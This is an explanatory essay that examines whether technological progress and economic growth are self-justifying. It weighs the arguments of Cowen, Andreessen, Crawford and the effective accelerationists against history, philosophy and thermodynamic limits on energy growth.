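# Is technological progress its own justification? Growth, acceleration and artificial intelligence

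## What do progress, growth and acceleration mean?

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do. Some people think it should go as fast as possible, especially in artificial intelligence. The most outspoken follow effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible growth of technology, intelligence and energy use. Critics answer that progress is a means to other things, such as health or free time, and that people who treat it as an end lose sight of the people it harms. The disagreement is much older than computers, and much of it comes from people using "progress", "growth" and "acceleration" almost interchangeably.

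Technological progress, as defined above, does not have to make anyone better off, so it includes a new nerve gas as well as a new vaccine. Economic growth is a rise in the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, which governments usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress.

Technological progress and economic growth can each happen without the other. Suppose a country's population grows by 2 percent a year and the extra workers farm new land with the old tools. GDP grows by 2 percent a year, although nobody has learned to do anything new. Now suppose shirtmakers find a way to sew a shirt in half the time, and decide to make the same number of shirts and go home at noon. Technology has advanced, but GDP hasn't changed because it doesn't count the extra free time.

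Steady growth can look like acceleration. A technology that improves by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and doubles again in the next 23, so the second doubling adds twice as much as the first and the line on the chart bends upward, even though the rate is still 3 percent. A rise in the rate from 0.5 percent to 1 percent is an acceleration, even though 1 percent is slow. So progress can go on for centuries without accelerating, and it can accelerate during a recession. Acceleration without any progress is possible only if a society is losing techniques but loses fewer of them each decade. Societies do lose techniques. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and civilisation, gives the example of Roman concrete, which builders did not rediscover until the eighteenth century.

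People who want to "speed things up" sometimes mean a one-off shift in which all progress happens earlier by the same amount. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "advancing progress". For example, the world of 2060 would arrive in 2050, and the world of 2110 in 2100.

### A test for treating progress as self-justifying

Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has as an end, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. People want a dentist's drill only because it helps relieve toothache, but they need no further reason to want the relief. Some things have both kinds of value. Understanding how stars burn may help engineers, and plenty of people would want to understand it even if it didn't.

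Critics of the case for speed object to treating progress as self-justifying, meaning good whatever its effects, so that no harm could count decisively against it. This attitude is stronger than the view that progress has final value, or is valuable for its own sake. A person can value knowledge for its own sake and still refuse to fund an experiment that would kill its subjects, because other values can outweigh a final value.

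One way to test whether someone treats technological progress as its own justification is to ask how large a particular harm would have to be before they would stop or slow the technology. Someone who says no harm would be enough is treating progress as self-justifying, while someone who says "I would stop if it left most people poorer" is judging it by a standard outside itself.

Few people give the second answer outright. Far more often, they grant that the costs are real but predict that later progress will make up for them. The prediction may be a good one, so we should ask again what would show that it had failed. If they take every harm as a reason for more of the same technology, and no record of harm could change their answer, then the prediction has the same effect as refusing to count costs at all.

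The test concerns what people would accept, which can differ from what they expect. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and who would stop if persuaded otherwise, does not treat progress as self-justifying, even if her critics think she is reckless. It would also be unfair to attribute that view to anyone because of a slogan alone.

### Four claims that people run together

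Defenders of technology make at least four different claims:

1. Past technological progress improved people's lives.
2. Future technological progress will improve people's lives.
3. People should speed technological progress up.
4. Technological progress is good whatever it does.

Evidence for the claims at the top of this list does not establish those at the bottom, though a speech in praise of innovation can move from one to the other in a minute or so. The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing a history of the idea of progress, asked separately whether life is still improving for most people and whether there is good reason to expect this to last. The historian J. B. Bury wrote in *The Idea of Progress* (1920) that science had advanced without a halt for three or four hundred years, but that this could hardly show what would happen over four hundred thousand. He added that researchers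 might run out of ways to improve their instruments long before they ran out of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry, few philosophers now defend the claim that humanity as a whole is steadily improving, and those who still defend progress mostly mean something that is possible, local and liable to reverse.

Expecting a good future at the present pace is not, on its own, a reason to speed up. The case for acceleration depends on what the extra speed changes. Cures arrive sooner, but so do weapons, and the people who have to write the rules have less time to do it. Someone can even want speed while expecting the future to be worse. For example, a general might want to move faster because he fears that a rival will build a terrible weapon first.

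The claim that progress is good regardless of its effects is of a different kind, because no historical evidence could support it. It would have to be true even if every invention had made people miserable. This is a problem for anyone who defends the claim by citing rising life expectancy, which matters only if long lives matter. In that case, progress is good because of its effects.

### Why the definition cannot settle the matter

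Progress is always good if we define it as improvement, as Bury did. For him, the idea of progress means that civilisation moves "in a desirable direction", so movement in any other direction is not progress. An essay in The Great Ideas (2022) reaches the same conclusion from grammar: "better" is the comparative of "good", so anyone who judges that life has changed for the better has made a moral judgement. Sidney Fay (1947), in *The Idea of Progress*, his presidential address to American historians, pointed out that under this definition nobody can prove scientifically that birth control, the New Deal or the atomic bomb was progress, because the verdict depends on what the judge values.

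On this definition, all progress is good, so calling a technology progress can't show that it is good. We have to find that out before we can use the word.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped the knocking that damaged car engines. Engines ran better, but the cars spread a poison that harms children's brains. The last country to ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars did so in 2021. The Consilience Project uses this example to distinguish technical advance from real progress, which it argues has to take account of side effects. By this definition, leaded petrol was never progress. The definition is consistent, but it would not have helped a motorist in 1925 find out whether the petrol was harmful. The motorist would have needed to ask a toxicologist, who could have answered without using the word "progress".

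Using both meanings in one argument causes a worse problem. Someone might argue, for example, that progress is good, that a new AI model is technological progress, and that the model is therefore good. The first premise is safe only if "progress" means improvement, and the second only if it means greater capability, so the conclusion does not follow. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer noticed the difficulty in 1857. He had been using "progress" as a neutral name for changes in the structure of societies, but decided he needed a word that did not suggest purpose and switched to "evolution" within months. By Bury's account, however, the public was soon using "evolution" with the same approval.

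### How a means became an end

Bury thought that belief in progress was an act of faith, like belief in providence, but that it had become the general test of social aims in the West. One of his examples is the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, where visitors admired the machinery and commentators saw signs that universal peace was approaching. He contrasted the technical advances that followed with the suffering of industrial workers, the strain of economic competition and the growing burden of preparing for war. He also held that the idea was modern, and that the obstacles to it gave way only from the sixteenth century on. Robert Nisbet, in *The Idea of Progress*, rejects this dating and finds faith in progress across some 2,500 years of writing. The American cultural historian Leo Marx is a better guide to what people thought progress was for.

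In 1987, Leo Marx published an essay titled "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?". In *Technology*, a later essay on the history of that word, Marx (2010) describes how the answer changed. Benjamin Franklin, Thomas Jefferson and the other republican thinkers of the eighteenth century admired machines, but they measured progress by people's liberation from kings, aristocrats and churches, and saw inventions as a means to that end. Franklin declined a patent on his stove, saying that he had enjoyed other people's inventions and should be glad to serve others with his own.

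By the 1840s, Marx argues, this distinction was fading. The merchants who founded the textile mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, worried about conditions in the factories, but they trusted that machinery would eventually make everyone prosperous and that private charity could fulfill their duties until then. When Senator Daniel Webster opened a stretch of railway in New Hampshire in 1847, he spoke of the railway and the telegraph as if they were human progress itself. Henry Thoreau, who was living at Walden Pond that year, called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". According to Marx, the faith that Thoreau and other dissenters rejected made mechanical advance a "self-justifying" goal.

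Webster also told his audience that he could not pretend to see where it was all heading. He was certain of the movement and celebrated it anyway, so he is open to Bury's objection that one has to know the destination to judge whether a movement is in a desirable direction. Still, he was a politician at a railway opening, with factory owners among his most influential constituents, and nobody there asked him what harm would have changed his mind. Speeches of this kind are good evidence of how an elite had begun to talk, but weaker evidence of what most Americans believed.

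The critic Lewis Mumford, whose books on technology include *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), called faith in technology the "myth of the machine". Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, sets out the argument in the magazine Compact. Believers credit technology itself for benefits but blame harms on accidents or human failures, such as misuse or careless deployment. McGlynn compares this to theodicy, the attempt in theology to explain evil without blaming God. He sees the same reasoning in talk about AI. Commentators blame schools for failing to adapt when students let a chatbot do their thinking, and politicians tell workers who fear for their jobs that they lack the right skills.

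This is an accusation of dishonest counting, and it bears directly on the claim that past progress improved lives. If a historian credits technology with penicillin but blames leaded petrol on human error, technology will appear to have done more good than harm whatever happened. The remedy is to apply the same rule to benefits and harms, and critics of technology have to follow it too. McGlynn lists falling marriage rates and weaker friendships in technologically advanced societies, but concedes that he is not asserting a clear causal link to the technologies he has in mind.

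Mumford went further and wrote that to the modern mind "no human sacrifice seems too great" when science and technology require it. This is almost word for word the attitude that the test for self-justification is meant to detect. It is surely exaggerated as a description of a whole culture, since governments did eventually ban leaded petrol. McGlynn thinks many accelerationists support Mumford's claim, because they accept that AI might end humanity and still want to continue. However, he names none of them, and accepting a risk is different from believing that no risk could be too high.

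Economic growth became an official aim later than any of this. The historian Matthias Schmelzer, in *The Hegemony of Growth* (2016), traces the change through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, and its forerunner. Officials had developed national accounts largely to manage the Depression and the Second World War. After 1945 governments began trying to raise the output that these accounts measured, and in 1961 the OECD's members adopted a joint target of 50 percent growth over the decade, or a little over 4 percent a year. Ministers came to expect growth to ease unemployment, quarrels over distribution and the rivalry with the Soviet bloc. Because it seemed useful for so many purposes, they had little reason to ask whether it was good. This attitude can easily become growth ideology, the belief that growth is always desirable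 and needs no further justification. Post-growth economists, who reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries, want to undo that belief. Schmelzer's history does not prove them right, since a goal can be sensible even if its origin is recent and rather accidental.

Two disputes remain, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether technological progress needs a justification beyond itself and, if so, whether the good it brings can justify it. The second is what causes the pursuit of endless growth. It might come from the laws of physics, from something that any sufficiently capable agent would want, AI systems included, or from the societies and markets that build those systems. Settling the second dispute would not settle the first, because growth could be worth having or worth resisting whether the push for it comes from nature or from markets.

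## Why do some people want technology to advance as fast as possible?

Most people who argue for speed value technology for the good it does. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this case most carefully in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which argues for economic growth in general rather than for AI. Summarising the book for Cato Unbound (2019), he wrote that a society should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

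Cowen starts from the familiar difficulty that almost any policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and it is hard to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. He avoids this problem by comparing societies with very large differences in wealth, where it mostly disappears. Life in Denmark is better than life in Burkina Faso for virtually everyone, and life in Denmark today is better than it was in 1930. He concludes that we should favour whatever turns the poorer kind of society into the richer kind, which mostly means long-lasting growth.

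### The arithmetic of compounding

If income grows at an annual rate g, after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting level. Over a century, 1 percent growth multiplies income by 1.01^100, or about 2.7, and 2 percent growth multiplies it by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. Starting from an average income of $20,000, the faster rate adds only $200 more in the first year, but after a century average income would be about $145,000 instead of $54,000.

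Cowen writes that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. (One point a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3 over 120 years.) He also calculates that if a country adds two points to its growth rate, its income after 55.5 years will be three times what it would otherwise have been.

These gains depend on the growth rate staying higher. A technology that only advances progress, in Ord's sense, makes everything arrive earlier. If everything arrived ten years early in an economy growing at 2 percent, people at every later date would be about 22 percent richer than otherwise. That is well worth having, but it would never grow to a factor of three. Someone who uses Cowen's figures to argue for faster AI has to show that AI would raise the growth rate for decades. In a 2024 interview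 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen explained why he doesn't expect AI to cause explosive growth. He also admits that economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but are much less certain which ones raise it significantly.

### What else Cowen's argument depends on

Economists often discount future benefits, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year people have to wait. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, which cancels most of the gain from compound growth. Cowen accepts discounting for financial flows, such as a company's profits, but not for well-being, because he doesn't think suffering matters less for happening later. The rate doesn't have to be exactly zero, only low enough for a much better future to weigh decisively in what we do now.

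A low discount rate isn't enough, because extra money does less for people who are already comfortable. Cowen concedes that a utilitarian, for whom only well-being counts, has "good but still modest" reasons to want more wealth beyond that point. He thinks the reasons are much stronger for a pluralist like himself, who also values things such as creativity and discovery. So in a country as rich as the United States, his case depends largely on those other values and on whether more wealth promotes them.

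His measure of wealth is broader than GDP. It includes leisure and environmental sustainability, so the shirtmakers who went home at noon would count as richer. It is hard to say how much richer, because people disagree about what a free afternoon is worth. A Cato Institute review of the book makes this objection, citing Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The objection barely weakens the comparison between Denmark and Burkina Faso. It is much stronger when a government has to choose between a little more output and a little more free time, and most actual choices are closer to that.

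Cowen treats rights as a constraint on policy, so he does not treat growth as self-justifying and would presumably refuse to raise the growth rate by enslaving people. But he says little about rights except that they exist, and calls them a kind of placeholder in the argument. This doesn't tell readers whether a government may flood an inhabited valley to build a dam, or whether an AI company may train a model on a novelist's books without asking her.

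Cowen's main fear about his own argument is that progress tends to fall back towards some average, which would make its lasting benefits an illusion. He also admits that growth may be bad for animals, because of factory farming, and that he doesn't know how to weigh their interests against ours. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled saying that the argument requires a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long, since over a very long one, keeping the world from ending matters more than making it richer.

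### The cost of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has a more urgent argument. Cowen's gains take decades to build up, while Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, counts people who will die while they wait. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

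1. AI will save lives.
2. If people develop AI more slowly, its benefits will arrive later.
3. Therefore, slowing AI down costs lives.

The first premise is a forecast that we can check one cause of death at a time. Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. For each of these, he needs evidence that AI reduces deaths in practice and that the people at risk will get it. He also shifts from saying that AI "can" save lives to saying, in the next paragraph, that slowing it "will" cost lives. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported the claim more cautiously, as being about what AI might do, which would imply only that slowing AI might cost lives.

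The second premise is also empirical, and it is true only where the benefit is waiting on better AI. Suppose an AI system can design promising drugs in a week, but hospitals already have more candidates than they can test. A faster system would add to the backlog without curing anyone sooner. The slowdown would also have to affect the AI that produces the benefit. A pause on training larger chatbots would not necessarily delay a program that reads X-rays, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. Andreessen could reply that medical researchers increasingly rely on the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so slowing those models would slow medical research too. That may well be right, but it needs evidence for the specific slowdown being proposed.

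Where both premises hold, the loss is easy to calculate. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and arrives two years late, 200,000 people die whom it would have saved. Critics who dismiss the manifesto as bluster should take this seriously. However, the loss is limited to two years of the treatment's benefits unless the delay becomes permanent. Andreessen fears that it can, and cites nuclear power, which he believes bad ideas "effectively outlawed."

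Andreessen's conclusion could mean that some people die because of the delay, which does follow. It could also mean that more people die in total, but that follows only if the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Fortune raised this point by asking about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen does not compare the deaths from waiting with the risk of going too fast in the manifesto.

Andreessen's word "murder" adds a moral premise that no forecast could establish, that failing to bring about a benefit is as bad as killing someone. Most people don't believe this. If it were true, an investor who funded a photo-sharing app when he could have funded a malaria vaccine would also be a murderer. Andreessen doesn't need the word, because preventable deaths matter a great deal even when they aren't murders.

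### Safety as a part of progress

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, defends technology but is much less hostile to caution. He argues in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that inventions and industry are valuable because they help people live well, not good "in themselves". He finished publishing the work as a series of essays in October 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version.

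Crawford calls his attitude to the harms of technology "solutionism". He explains in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* that this means accepting that benefits come with costs and risks, including "rogue AI", and investigating at the first hint of trouble. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, while Crawford thinks that some solutions come from law, education or culture. He cites road safety, which is partly due to seat belts and air bags, and partly to driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving.

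The cost-of-delay argument leaves out the harm that delay can prevent, as Crawford's history of drug testing helps to show. In 1938 American law began to require companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. By 1959 guidelines from scientists at the Food and Drug Administration called for year-long studies in rats of any drug that patients would take regularly. If a drug is safe and effective, people die during that year who could have lived, but if it is poisonous, the delay saves lives. The testers don't know in advance which kind of drug they have.

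His account of smog is more mixed than it first appears. A medical journal warned about the dangers of car exhaust in 1923. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry, who had earlier developed processes for refining oil, demonstrated a small catalytic device that cleaned polluted air, and by 1975 catalytic converters were standard on new American cars. By the early 1980s, emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96 percent below the levels of the 1960s. Engineers did repair damage that other engineers had done, but it took half a century, and clean air laws pushed the car companies into an intense research program. Anyone who expects later technology to make up for the harms of AI should ask who will require the companies to build it.

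Crawford denies that safety and progress trade off, because "health and safety are a part of progress". This is true if "progress" means improvement. But a year of safety testing still delays a technology, and someone has to decide whether the delay is worth it. On his definition, an engineer who holds back a dangerous AI model for six months may be advancing progress, so a person can accept Crawford's whole philosophy and still want AI companies to slow down.

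### Who treats progress as an end?

Cowen and Crawford both treat progress mainly as a means. Cowen wants growth because he thinks wealthier societies have more of many good things, and Crawford wants technology to help people flourish. Crawford explicitly rejects worshipping progress for its own sake, and Cowen's belief in absolute rights rules it out. It would be fairer for critics to ask whether growth produces the benefits the two writers claim.

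Andreessen is harder to place because his manifesto supports two readings. Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, suggested to him that it was mainly about technology and growth as forces that can improve people's lives. Many lines fit this reading. Andreessen writes that the combination of technology and markets "serves us", and he values material abundance partly because it leaves people free to choose how to live. The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* describes him less kindly, as having a dial in his brain labelled "Progress" that he has turned up to the maximum. Other lines fit that description, such as his wish to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

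One of his best-known lines is that "everything good is downstream of growth". Taken literally, this makes growth a means to the good things it produces, though it sounds like devotion to growth as an end. But if every good thing comes from growth, it would never make sense to give up some growth for the sake of something else. The claim is also false if friendship and music are good, because people had both long before there was significant economic growth.

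Andreessen names no harm in the manifesto that would persuade him to slow down. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", and his remedy for problems that technology creates is more technology. This argument has the same effect as refusing to count harms, even though he cares about the benefits. Still, people don't write manifestos to list exceptions, and he might well name a limit if pressed. His firm continues to promote the essay, and in January 2026 it reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it. Some e/acc supporters make a different kind of argument, which starts from thermodynamics rather than from what people need.

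### What AI executives write about technology

Three authors can't show how common these attitudes are among the people who run and fund AI companies. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to find out by coding texts those people had published. He uses "doctrine" to mean an excessive trust in technology as the superior way to solve complicated social problems. He identified 19 executives and investors, collected 32 of their texts, and chose 14 for close study: two each by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja, all from 2017 or later.

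He labelled sentences by whether they expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and by how they responded to worries about AI. Each label has a weight of 1 or 2, and he adjusted the counts for length. In his example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the main driver of progress (weight 2) and four that overemphasise efficiency (weight 1). That makes three and two per thousand words, so they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. The text's "adherence" is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. A second score measures how one-sided the text is.

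The executives differed widely. The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine. Andreessen's two essays and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* leaned strongly towards it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned strongly against it. In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promised a far better future and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks but managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which Pérez-Urbina found no acknowledged concerns.

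The finding about risks depends partly on the scoring. Acknowledging a risk counts one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy counts two points in favour. In a 1954 talk, Houdry warned of air pollution and then showed his audience a device to reduce it. His talk would probably score as a symptom of excessive faith in technology, even though a technical remedy is sometimes the right one.

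Pérez-Urbina also reports that the executives' writing became more polarised, and generally more favourable to the doctrine, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven executives scored higher in their second text than in their first. But only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the launch and one from after it, so only their scores can show a change across that date. Pichai's texts are a newspaper article arguing for regulation and a post about a summit on AI, and he may simply have been writing for different occasions, as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges. Pérez-Urbina also notes that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious confidence in technology date from after the launch. But ten of the 14 texts do, so we would expect three or four of any five to be that recent even if nothing had changed.

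A sample of 14 is too small to settle the matter. Pérez-Urbina reports no second coder to check his labels against, and he describes the scores as rough guides to where a closer reading is worthwhile, not as measures of what anyone believes. The sample leaves out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who had published nothing that met his criteria. It also ends in February 2025, and these positions can change quickly. Altman's two texts appeared two months apart in 2024, and the first scored as moderately favourable to the doctrine and the second as extremely favourable.

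## Does physics give us a reason to pursue growth?

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) begin their case for growth with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They set it out in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points in the newsletter of a member with the pseudonym Beff.

The argument uses two terms from physics, free energy and entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in a litre of petrol. After an engine burns the petrol, all the energy still exists, but most of it has spread through the air as faint warmth that can't do work. Physicists say the engine has dissipated the energy. Entropy measures this spreading. It is roughly the number of ways the molecules could be arranged without anyone noticing a difference, and it doesn't fall in an isolated system.

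With these terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better because they can find new sources of energy.
3. A civilisation with competitive markets does it better still. (The founders credit the philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.)
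4. Therefore, people should help civilisation to expand its intelligence and energy use as far as possible, beyond the solar system and in machines as well as human bodies.

They call this following the "will of the universe".

### What England's work shows

The claim about matter comes from the physicist Jeremy England. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, builds on an equation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Take a collection of jostling particles that an outside force keeps pushing, such as light or an electric field. Compare the chance that the particles follow a certain path with the chance that they follow it backwards when the force also runs backwards:

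P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat that the particles release along the way, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. So changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo.

England suggests that this can make matter look adapted to its surroundings. The force gives the particles enough energy to get over a barrier into a new arrangement. If the energy then leaks away as heat, they can't easily get back. Over time the system accumulates changes made when it happened to absorb energy well. In one experiment he cites, researchers put 40 conducting beads in oil under a high voltage. Randomly arranged beads tended to gather into branching shapes, which dissipated energy faster.

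Crooks's equation doesn't show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, as the e/acc founders conclude. Its exponential compares the probability of a path with that of its reverse, and it doesn't rank different futures by how much they dissipate. When England compares two outcomes, their probabilities depend on dissipation, but also on how much energy each arrangement holds and how easily the particles can reach it. He sets the last two factors aside by assuming that a vast range of arrangements are equal in both, and he calls the assumption about reachability a speculative hypothesis that researchers must test in particular systems.

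He also warns that dissipation need not rise over time. Enough energy can make a goblet vibrate, but it can also shatter the glass into "a pile of broken shards", which absorbs much less energy. Close to equilibrium, systems settle into the state that produces the least entropy. The beads did tend toward greater dissipation, but beads in oil are very different from stock markets, and his work doesn't establish that matter in general behaves this way.

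### Fires, stars and fire brigades

Even if matter did have this tendency, it wouldn't obviously favour intelligence. The Sun gives off nearly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. An e/acc supporter could answer that we should compare equal masses. A human body does give off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun, but burning petrol gives off far more than either.

A better answer is that intelligent beings, unlike fires, look for more fuel when theirs runs out. People burn oil that no wildfire could have reached. That is true, but it describes how people have chosen to use their intelligence, and they also use it to put out fires, which stops free energy from turning into heat.

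Sunlight also dissipates without computers. When it falls on dark rock, it turns into heat almost at once. If someone covers the rock with solar panels to power a data centre, the same energy turns into heat slightly later. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, the astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that solar power adds heat mainly by capturing light that the ground would have reflected. A civilisation that runs on sunlight could be marvellous and still barely change the planet's total dissipation.

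### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality go from what is to what ought to be without explaining how the second follows from the first. The e/acc argument does the same, going from premises about how matter behaves to a conclusion about what people should do.

A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the objection with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. The doctor explains the nitrogen cycle at length, but even if his science is perfect, it gives her no reason to die.

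We could fill the gap with an extra premise, that people ought to promote whatever physics makes likely. But few people would accept this premise once they saw what it implies. Thermodynamics makes it likely that, in the very long run, free energy will run out and all life will end, and nobody thinks we should hasten that. Also, if growth is inevitable, it doesn't need our help, and if people can prevent it, physics doesn't settle whether it happens, so they need some other reason to choose it.

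The founders seem to have another reason for pursuing growth, which is to spread "the light of consciousness". They say nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic advantage, but they offer no evidence for this. Suppose they are wrong, and unconscious machines capture energy best. If the founders would be sorry to see such machines take over, they value consciousness, and more dissipation is at most a means to it. If they wouldn't be sorry, they are treating growth as self-justifying, and very few people would want to join them.

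### The argument from survival

The best e/acc reply appeals to survival instead of cosmic duty. The founders argue that an adaptive civilisation will eventually outperform a static one, and that trying to keep humanity as it is would be likely to end in catastrophe. People who want their way of life to last therefore have a reason to pursue growth, because otherwise others will replace them, much as expanding firms displace their competitors. This argument avoids Hume's objection because it starts from something people want. It also has some historical support, since British steamships helped to defeat a much larger empire in the Opium War of 1839–42.

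However, this argument only justifies growing fast enough to keep up with actual rivals, and that pace may be much slower than the fastest possible growth. Humanity as a whole has no known rivals. The argument also assumes that a society stops adapting when it stops growing, but a country can invent vaccines, rebuild its cities and change its laws without using more energy.

It also matters what survives. The founders have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, so they could count it as a success if machines replaced us. A woman who supports growth to keep her grandchildren safe gains nothing if machines displace them. The founders also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher as a reason to prefer competition to central control. The theorem links the rate at which a population's average fitness changes to how much fitness varies within it. But fitness in biology means success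 at reproducing, and a parasite such as a tapeworm can be very fit in that sense.

Growth might even end a civilisation. Balbi and Lingam describe species that pursue exponential growth in energy use until their planet is too hot to live on. They suggest that the longest-lasting species may be those that slowed or stopped their growth.

### How long energy use can grow on Earth

The usual yardstick for very large energy use is the Kardashev scale. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to classify possible alien civilisations. In its modern form, a civilisation that uses P watts has the level

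K = (1/10) × log₁₀(P / 1,000,000)

Each level takes ten billion times more power than the one below it. Level 1 is 10,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), level 2 is roughly the output of a star, and level 3 is roughly that of a galaxy. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts, which puts us at 0.73. The scale doesn't measure knowledge or welfare. If engineers found a way to do everything we do now with half the energy, we would fall to 0.70.

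If energy use grows from today's 20 terawatts by 2.3 percent a year, which is close to its past rate, it will multiply by ten every century. After t years it will be 20 × 10^(t/100) terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times what we use now. Since 10^3.78 is about 6,000, our energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 380 years.

The physicist Tom Murphy calculates in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that if our energy use kept growing at the same rate from 18 terawatts, it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the part the Earth reflects, in just over 400 years. We would need the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. The last step is impossible because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

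Fusion power wouldn't remove the limit, because nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, and heat from fusion adds to the heat from the Sun. By Murphy's formula, once waste heat equalled the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature would be about 63°C, compared with 15°C today. A few decades later it would reach the boiling point of water.

Serious damage would come sooner. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid warming of about 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Their own formula gives that much warming when waste heat reaches about 20 watts per square metre, or about 10,000 terawatts over the whole Earth. A civilisation that ran on fusion and stayed on its planet would therefore warm it by that much almost exactly when it reached level 1. At 2.3 percent growth, we would get there in about 270 years. Halving the growth rate would only postpone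 this, roughly doubling the time.

Murphy uses his calculation to illustrate how absurd it is to extrapolate past growth, not as a forecast. He expects energy use to level off or decline long before the oceans boil. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases we have added. The limit rules out Andreessen's goal of driving energy use "to infinity", but it doesn't justify cancelling power stations in the near future.

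*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that physical limits will eventually stop economic growth but are too distant to prevent an AI boom this century. This is reasonable as a claim about whether a boom could start, but faster growth would reach those limits sooner. If a boom raised energy use by 30 percent a year, energy use would reach 120,000 terawatts in about 33 years.

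### Growth in space

Balbi and Lingam accept that a civilisation could move its power stations and heavy industry into space and so pass level 1 without overheating its home planet. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs, but at 2.3 percent growth we would be using all of it in about 950 years.

Beyond the solar system, geometry limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth there as "slow and cubic". A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed occupies a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. After t years the volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 1 percent after 300 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. This holds even at the speed of light. Expansion could continue for millions of years, but it could not sustain exponential growth for that long.

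### Growth without more energy

The economy could also grow in value while its energy use stays flat. People already pay for counselling, music and legal advice, which use little energy. Murphy reports that the energy needed per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1 percent a year. He doubts this can continue forever, partly because efficiency has limits. LED lamps, for example, are already within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

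Murphy also makes an argument about prices. Suppose that half the economy depends on physical resources, and that this half stops growing while the total still rises tenfold each century. The physical share falls to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two, so food and energy become almost free. Murphy thinks this is impossible, because one person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price. This is the weakest part of his case. Air is essential too, and it is free because there is more than enough of it. If the population were stable and a fixed supply of energy met everyone's needs, energy could also stay cheap.

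In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky makes an argument that applies to value as well as energy. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, and we couldn't leave the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He concludes that growth must slow down, collapse, or speed up and then hit its limits.

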